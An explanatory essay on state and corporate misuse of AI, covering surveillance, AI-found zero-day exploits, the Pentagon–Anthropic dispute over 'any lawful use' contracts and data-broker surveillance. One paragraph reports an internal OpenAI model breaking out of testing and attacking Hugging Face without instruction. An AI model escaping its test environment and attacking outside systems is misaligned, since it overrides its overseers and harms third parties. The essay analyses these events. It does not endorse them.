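# Government and corporate misuse of AI, and the choice between open, regulated and classified AI research

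## What misuse by governments and companies means

Official misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harmful use of AI by a government, a company or both. It includes surveillance that suppresses dissent, weapons that attack without a human decision, and tools that help a leader seize or keep power. The term also covers uses that are lawful where they happen, because a government can write laws that permit its own conduct. Concern has grown with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, because one such model can do many kinds of work for whoever controls it.

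Much official misuse does not require such advanced technology. According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Politics of AI Surveillance*, the Chinese state combines cameras, facial recognition and WiFi surveillance in an Integrated Joint Operations Platform to suppress dissent among the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. There are also cases in democracies. Green, in *Protecting the public from ‘lawless AI’*, reports the argument of Karen Yeung, a scholar of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, that public bodies routinely use facial recognition without proper regard for the laws that bind state power. Companies can also act without government involvement. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Facebook once manipulated the news feeds of over half a million users to change the emotional content of what they posted. The effect was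 modest, and people may disagree about whether it amounts to misuse.

Government misuse of AI does not fit neatly into the usual categories of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Under malicious use it lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but it has no heading there for a state's surveillance of its own people. Such surveillance is deliberate, so it is not a malfunction, but "malicious" is an odd word for it if the officials who run it sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

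Accidents are easier to distinguish from misuse because nobody chose the harmful act. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on state control of AI, describes a recent case in which an internal OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any instruction to do so. Criminals and terrorists choose to cause harm, but they act against the law and the state opposes them.

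Attacks by hostile states are hard to classify because those states are governments too. The distinction depends on whether the victims have their own government on their side. A hospital hacked by a foreign intelligence service does, but people whose own government turns AI on them do not. One government may also see an operation as defence while another sees it as aggression. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, and they concede that readers could draw the boundary of malicious use in several places.

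### Why the usual remedy fails

The state normally restrains whoever misuses a dangerous tool. Police investigate, prosecutors charge, courts punish, and regulators revoke licences. These safeguards depend on the state not being the one misusing the tool, because a victim of police misuse has no other police force to turn to.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why checks on government use of AI are weak. Governments will use frontier models in the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, where they have exclusive powers. This work is often secret, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee it. The company that supplies the model is also poorly placed to oversee its use, because government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what the government did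 with the model. Forethought adds that AI can replace the officials and soldiers who now sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders.

AI makes secret government decisions harder to oversee. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks notes that classification already hides national security decisions from most outsiders. Classified information is legally restricted to people with a government clearance and a need to know it. US courts largely defer to the executive on these matters, and Congress has few staff and limited expertise. Agencies now use AI systems in this classified work, and even the people who use them often cannot tell why a system made a given recommendation. An overseer with access to the classified information may therefore still be unable to learn how a decision was made.

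Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, reviews the book in which Deeks develops this argument and highlights its finding that, in the United States, only the executive branch has set substantive rules for its own national security AI. Patel doubts that technology companies will fill the gap, since they have pushed hard for government to adopt AI and have warned against regulating it. Some checks have worked, however. Patel notes that Deeks describes two cases where public pushback led agencies to change their plans. Congress has also required officials to review secret surveillance rulings for declassification, and the published versions have let outsiders judge whether some programmes were legal. But each of these checks depended on someone outside the programme first learning that it existed.

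### What each side brings

A government and a company can build things together that neither could build alone. The company has the models, the computing power and the engineers who know how to use them. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and requires specialists whom few public bodies employ. Many technology companies also hold large amounts of personal data that they gathered while selling something else.

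The government contributes money and powers that no company can buy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that the US Defense Department earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine notable AI firms in one fiscal year. That is small against a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion, and the figure doesn't measure wrongdoing. A government can also compel people to hand over records, arrest or kill people, and make it a crime to reveal what it is doing.

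The effect of combining government and corporate misuse is clearest in surveillance. Brundage and colleagues observed that authoritarian states could already collect data on most of their citizens, but that using the data efficiently cost too much for many of them. AI lowers that cost because it can pick out the likely leaders of a dissident network, or the few seconds of video that a human agent should watch. They added that in democracies, the state may have limited legal authority to shape what people see and read, but companies have the technical means to do it. A legal limit on the state therefore protects people less if the state can get the same result from a company.

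### One capability, several uses

Dual-use research or technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues consider AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and give as one example a system that examines software for flaws.

Such a system searches a program for a mistake that would let an outsider do something the programmer meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password. The next step is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, no repair exists and the exploit is called a "zero-day". A defender, a thief and a spy may all do the same work up to this point. The defender then tells the maker, who repairs the flaw. The thief breaks in before the flaw is repaired, and the spy has reason to keep it secret for as long as it remains useful.

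All three uses were visible in 2026. Anthropic, an AI company, restricts who may use its model Mythos, which is strong at this work. On the defensive side, Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, reports from unnamed sources that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency scans government code with Mythos. A US official also said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that this happened in an exercise and was not an outside breach.

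Criminals have acquired the same kind of skill. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In May 2026, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to attack many targets at once, but its own errors probably interfered, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. By November, hackers had gone further. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google says the hackers' system succeeded on its own, though it gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces.

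Governments also use AI for espionage. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, uses Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations, and that Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the agency. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would help to infiltrate networks in countries like China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. State-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia also use AI to research vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

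The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI that finds software flaws. Either way, a ban on building such AI would deprive defenders of it along with everyone else.

### Four roles of one government

The US government's dealings with Anthropic also show that a government can be a customer, a regulator, a protector of secrets and a possible misuser of AI at once. The NSA is a customer. As a regulator, the administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which Leicht recounts took it off the market for a time. Under Executive Order 14409, the government also plans to keep secret which models count as dangerous enough for special treatment. Its possible misuse of AI was at issue when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because, according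 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

These roles interfere with one another. A regulator that also needs the product has a reason to go easy on its maker, or to punish the maker for refusing a sale. An agency with the power to classify information can classify the evidence of its own conduct. The government and the leading companies also have little reason to expose each other. Leicht describes their relationship as co-dependent, because the government needs the companies for its strategic edge and the companies will accept a great deal of government control to keep competing.

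### What can be restricted, and how

"AI research" is too broad a category for deciding what to publish, because a company or a government can restrict one layer of the work while leaving another open.

| Layer | What it contains | What someone who obtains it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and training methods | Papers and know-how about building models | Try to reproduce a model, given chips, data and skilled staff |
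| Code | The programs that train and run a model | Skip much of the engineering, though not the computing cost |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model and alter it, including its safeguards |
| Test results | Evidence of what a model can do and where its safeguards fail | Judge the danger, or learn where to attack |
| Data | Training material, and personal records that a tool searches | Train another model, or identify and track people |
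| Applications | Finished tools, such as a face-recognition or targeting system | Put the capability to use without building it |

Ideas and code spread quickly. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. A model's weights are easier to guard while they stay on a company's servers, because a rival who knows the method must still pay for the training. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can run the model where no one monitors it. In misuse by officials, the applications and data often matter more than the weights, and keeping the weights secret does not restrain an agency that already has lawful access to the model.

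There are five broad ways to treat a layer. Open publication lets anyone read, copy or download the work. Public regulation leaves the work in private hands but limits what developers or users may do, through rules that anyone can read and contest. Under restricted access, a developer offers a model or a finding only to vetted users. Export controls require a government licence before technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. Classification is the most restrictive, since it can hide both the work and the reasons for hiding it. These treatments can be combined. For example, a company might publish a training method but keep the weights private, while the government classifies its tests of the finished model.

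Brundage and 25 colleagues were early to ask whether security might justify withholding or delaying some machine learning findings. Researchers in the field then routinely shared papers and often code. Computer security offered a precedent, because researchers there commonly withhold an exploit until the software's developer has had time to fix the flaw. Brundage and colleagues suggested studying risk assessment before publication, access through a central provider that keeps the technical details to itself, and selective sharing among trusted organisations. They endorsed no particular scheme and doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully work, since well-resourced actors can steal it.

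### Secrecy as protection and secrecy as cover

Publishing an exploit before a fix exists gives every reader a way to attack vulnerable computers, and releasing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would let more people find new exploits. Keeping exploits and weights secret can therefore protect the public, but it also conceals what insiders do. An agency that wants to spy through a software flaw has to leave it unfixed, including on computers that its own country's citizens use, and very few people will know that it made that choice.

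Leicht says the security risks are real and a state has a duty not to ignore them. But Leicht also argues that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge to handle the next problem, so control becomes more concentrated with each crisis. According to Forethought, attempts to take over a country, the extreme case, typically need secrecy because too many people would resist if they knew.

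Brundage and colleagues saw a smaller version of the danger in companies, which might cite the risk of misuse when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors. They asked anyone who restricts AI research to state the reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. A company can usually do that without revealing the finding itself, but it is much harder for a classified programme because the reasons are often secret too.

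## How military and intelligence contracts shape what AI is used for

A government agency's contract with the company supplying a frontier model can specify what officials may do with the model. Few outsiders read those terms if the work is military or secret. Some of the US military's AI contracts became public in 2026 because a news outlet sued for the records and one supplier took its dispute with the Pentagon to court.

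### From prototype to classified network

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of records about these deals, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The prototypes later became the basis of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

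The agreements covered much more than software. The companies promised to advise the department on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models, and run scenario exercises with the military. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She would rather rely on independent assessors. A supplier may also learn a good deal about what the military plans to do with AI without knowing what the military actually did with it.

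Later amendments widened the deals, but the government withheld the descriptions of what it had added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026. Under an amended contract of that date, OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, possibly at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government blacked out all of the contract's "System Oversight" section. The records on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the Pentagon had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

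In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both told The Intercept that these were drafts, which the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. The documents are therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wanted at some stage of the talks, not of what OpenAI accepted.

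A request for fewer refusals can have an innocent reason. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Safeguards that suit the general public can get in the way of a public health agency. But refusals are also one of the few limits that stay with a model wherever it runs, including on a network its maker cannot see.

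### The lawful-use clause

AI companies usually set limits through a usage policy, which lists uses the customer agrees to avoid. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the Pentagon policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

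A lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, regardless of the company's own limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every department contract to buy AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

Under a usage policy, an official who wants to use AI in a new way has to check that both the law and the company allow it. A lawful-use clause removes the company's say and leaves only the legal question, which the department's own lawyers answer first, often in secret. The permitted uses can also grow without any change to the contract, since an administration can rewrite its own directives, which are the only substantive rules that Deeks found for US national security AI.

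The Intercept reports that Anthropic's competitors Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Google and xAI did not answer questions about their contracts. Google and OpenAI both once had broader restrictions than Anthropic's two exceptions. OpenAI's terms banned all military use until 2024, and Google banned weapons and surveillance uses until 2025.

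It is hard to know how effective OpenAI's restrictions are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the safeguards in the OpenAI deal as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he runs a rival company and wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic. Much depends on how the restrictions are worded. A ban that covers only surveillance that is already illegal would add nothing to a lawful-use clause, while a broader ban would mean that the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it refused to give Anthropic.

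### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon raised no security objection to Anthropic's usage policy in that time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and government customers praised the product.

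The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the private talks as respectful throughout. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic did not suit it.

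Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the Anthropic executive Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon would bar it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the military. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. It would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

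These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep in military systems and the second implies that it is too valuable to lose. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court in this dispute had to decide whether the Act can force a company to supply a model on terms it has refused. The threat still matters to other companies, because it suggests that a supplier who objects to a use may not be free to withdraw.

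Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

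Hegseth signed a formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons two days earlier in a four-page memo. It cited Anthropic's insistence on limits beyond those in law, its statements to the press, and the possibility that it would disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. It also mentioned that Anthropic had once questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and to concerns Anthropic had raised with the contractor Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had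 been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to actions taken under one of them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco before District Judge Rita Lin.

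Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation before her. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

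On 27 August Lin decided the case itself, again largely for Anthropic. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign-made technology. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic meant to sabotage anything, and the government had by then backed away from its claim that the company kept a back door into Claude. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based that claim largely on the company's public criticism.

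Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech, and had penalized Anthropic without first giving it a hearing. She gave particular weight to the government's threat to declare Anthropic essential, its continued negotiations after the designation, and its ongoing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, uses Mythos. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

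The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

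This second designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motives are irrelevant. As Bot Mutiny reports, the judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions". Anthropic argued that it has no remote switch to turn off a deployed model. The judges answered that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic will keep influencing what Claude does because it trains each one. They said the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber", and did not have to examine every contractor's every use of Claude before breaking with Anthropic completely.

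The two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech in much the same dispute. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They may have differed partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin's case included the posts by Trump and Hegseth and a ban that reached companies' purely civilian business with Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as a procurement decision. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law.

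Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words like "sabotage", and read it as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, the law would not cover an honest company that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It told the judges that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

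The rehearing request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the district court closed its case with the August ruling, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. At the start of December 2026, one designation against Anthropic had been struck down, but the other was still in force and was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

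### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress but not Anthropic's executives, so a company that can decide which lawful operations its product may support gains some control over military policy that the public cannot take back at an election. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

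As an example of how this could go wrong, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably see it as asking a software company for permission. The D.C. majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

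Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, should make military decisions. It objects to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because Claude cannot yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. The maker of a model often knows its failures better than the customer does, and it can state those limits without usurping the customer's authority, just as a crane manufacturer can state a maximum load without usurping the builder's. But this argument will no longer give Anthropic a reason to refuse if models become reliable enough.

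The objection to mass surveillance is different and will probably get stronger as models improve. Anthropic argues that existing law was not written for what AI can now do with information about Americans. Many privacy rules were written when analysing everyone's records was impractical, and agencies can lawfully buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would then permit surveillance that no legislature considered and approved. This weakens the Pentagon's argument from democratic accountability, because voters and their representatives have hardly chosen a policy that exists only because the law is out of date.

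The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but it tells both sides that people's privacy should not depend on a company's goodwill. Google and OpenAI abandoned their earlier bans, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks, which supports EFF's point. A company's limits also bind only the agencies that use its product, so an agency that dislikes them can buy from another company. If Congress passed a law setting limits, they would apply whichever model an agency used.

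One can accept the Pentagon's principle and still reject what it did to Anthropic. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to buy, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company went much further. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members now fear similar treatment without warning. A company that knows it could lose billions of dollars has a strong reason not to voice doubts about a military use.

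### What a contract can do on a closed network

Even a limit in a signed contract may do little once the model is running. After Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts that officials type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov keeps risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them and the scoring system cannot block anything. Lin found that the usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

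Suppose an intelligence analyst used Claude Gov to assemble profiles of thousands of American protesters. The contract would forbid it, but Anthropic would receive no alert. The analyst, some colleagues and perhaps a contractor would know, but they could face prosecution for revealing classified work. Anthropic would have to learn of the profiles before it could sue for breach or refuse to renew the contract because of them.

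Anthropic appears to know little about how the military uses Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had announced the ban. This may not have broken any rule, because the ban allowed six months for the transition and a person may have approved each target. But when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he did not know.

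An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the Maduro operation, and Michael later listed the question among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. Suppliers can still ask such questions, but other companies will have noticed that doing so can count against them.

Company engineers working inside the military could learn more, since they may well see how people use the model. OpenAI's amended contract provides for such engineers, and Anthropic reportedly has some at the NSA. If they saw a forbidden use, however, secrecy law could prevent them from describing it to colleagues without clearance, including the executives who would have to act on it. Their job is also to make the system work for the customer, which makes it awkward for them to police how the customer uses it.

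Training is a firmer limit, because a model trained to refuse certain requests does so without anyone at the company watching. Users may still find ways around the refusals, and the model may misread an innocent request. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before approving it, so it can find refusals it doesn't want and reject that version. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports the government's reply that AI models are too large and opaque for it to evaluate as it would hardware. That is a fair worry, but it applies to OpenAI's models as much as to Anthropic's.

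The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for companies to limit how their models are used by training them to refuse. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude through training as part of the danger the Pentagon was entitled to avoid. A written promise does not interfere with an operation, but the company cannot enforce it. A refusal trained into the model might stop a forbidden use, so the Pentagon can call it manipulation of the product.

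A contract limit still has some value. An official who doubts an order can point to it, and a government lawyer may advise against a use that would put the department in breach. The limit also gives a whistleblower a written standard to measure conduct against. These benefits depend on people inside the government who are willing to object. The risk scores in Claude Gov are a record of use that the government already holds. An inspector general or a congressional investigator with the right clearance could also examine such records without the company seeing them, if the government gave them access.

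## How company data and AI combine into state surveillance

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because of the personal data that agencies can buy. Companies collect this data, and an agency buys it or orders them to hand it over. The agency then merges it with other records, identifies the people in it, ranks them, and sends officers after some of them. AI helps at almost every step, and an early mistake is hard to spot later.

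### From a company's records to an arrest

Companies gather most of the data for ordinary reasons. A phone company has to track which mast a handset is near, a bank has to record payments, and a weather app asks for a user's location, which the company behind it may sell. AI makes more of this data usable because speech recognition turns recorded calls into searchable text and image models can describe hours of video. Some of the data is wrong from the start because people share phones, move house without telling anyone, and speak dialects that transcription software handles badly.

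AI changes little about how companies hand over data, but it gives an agency a reason to want far more of it, since a billion location points are worthless to a buyer who can't analyse them. Information about the data's quality tends to get lost in the handover. For example, a company may know that it only guessed a customer's home address, while the agency's copy doesn't mark the address as a guess.

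To merge the records, software has to determine whether the M. Garcia in a health file is the Maria Garcia who registered a car. AI can match people even when their names are spelled differently in different records, and can extract names and addresses from scanned documents that clerks once had to read. A wrong match puts someone else's history in a person's file, and the officials who later read it have no sign of the error.

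Identification means putting a name to a face, a phone or an anonymous account. Face recognition software compares a picture with a database and returns the closest candidates, even if the right person isn't in it. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photo to blurry footage from a shop.

Small error rates do the most damage when a model ranks people. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are planning violence, and a model flags 99% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people. A model that learned from past arrests may also rank people highly because police already patrolled their neighbourhood, rather than because they are more dangerous.

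Finally, officers act, and AI lets them act faster because they can get a list of names on a phone instead of asking an analyst. An officer with many names to get through may treat a lead as a conclusion. The person they visit seldom learns which record led to the visit, so he cannot correct it, and officers may return because of the same mistake.

### What it costs to read everyone's messages

The need for human readers used to limit this kind of surveillance. If a million people each produce 5,000 words a day in messages, emails, posts and transcribed calls, the total is five billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading it all would take about 41,700 people. At $160 a day each, they would cost about $6.7 million a day.

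Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English needs roughly four tokens for every three words, so five billion words come to about 6.7 billion tokens. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million tokens written. At those prices, reading all five billion words costs about $333 a day, and writing a 100-token note on each person adds $40. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, launched that November at $5 and $25, would do the same job for about $36,000 a day. When prices change, the reading cost can be recalculated at about $6,700 a day for every dollar charged per million input tokens.

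These figures assume that the agency already has all the text, that the model reads each word once, and that the supplier permits the work. They leave out storage, engineers and checking the results. If the model flags 1% of the population, officials have 10,000 files to check, which 200 people could do in a day at 50 files each. An agency could find 200 people and keep their work secret far more easily than it could with 41,700.

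### What US law requires a warrant for

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge before they search a home or listen to a phone call. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been over a week or more. Police can get many other business records, such as a list of the numbers someone called, with a subpoena or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant.

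These rules were designed for cases where the government compels a company to hand over data, and they restrict purchases much less. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids phone and email companies to give customer records to the government without legal process. It does not cover most data brokers, the firms that collect personal information from apps, shops and public registers and sell it. A broker can therefore sell an agency a record of someone's movements that the agency would need a warrant to demand from the phone company. Agencies' lawyers argue that buying what any private customer could buy is not a search. *Carpenter* did not address purchases, and bills in Congress to limit them have yet to become law.

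Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also allows the government to collect foreign intelligence without individual warrants, as CBS News explained in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). A special court approves the general rules once a year, and US companies must hand over the communications of foreigners abroad whom the NSA selects. The NSA may not target Americans, but it collects what Americans write or say to its targets. FBI agents can search the stored messages for a particular American, usually without a warrant.

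Section 702 expired in June 2026, after President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies turned many Democrats against renewal. Collection has continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement.

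A warrant requirement would probably cover searches for a named American. But the government could also use a language model to search a whole store of messages for anyone who sounds angry about a policy, without naming anyone. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as a search of every American whose messages are stored or of none.

### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir, a US data-analysis company, built a tool called ELITE for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ELITE maps people whom ICE might deport, opens a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Its AI is partly generative and, according to Tech Policy Press, helps officers extract information from records and warrants. ELITE is one of the better documented US cases because journalists have obtained internal records. 404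 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the first report on it in January 2026, draws on ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. The outlet then published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources, and the list seems to be growing. In August 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported on records that indicate ICE wants to put data from the broker LexisNexis into a Palantir system. Two months later, *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reported that, according to internal government documents, Palantir was preparing to enter voter data into a surveillance tool it had built for ICE.

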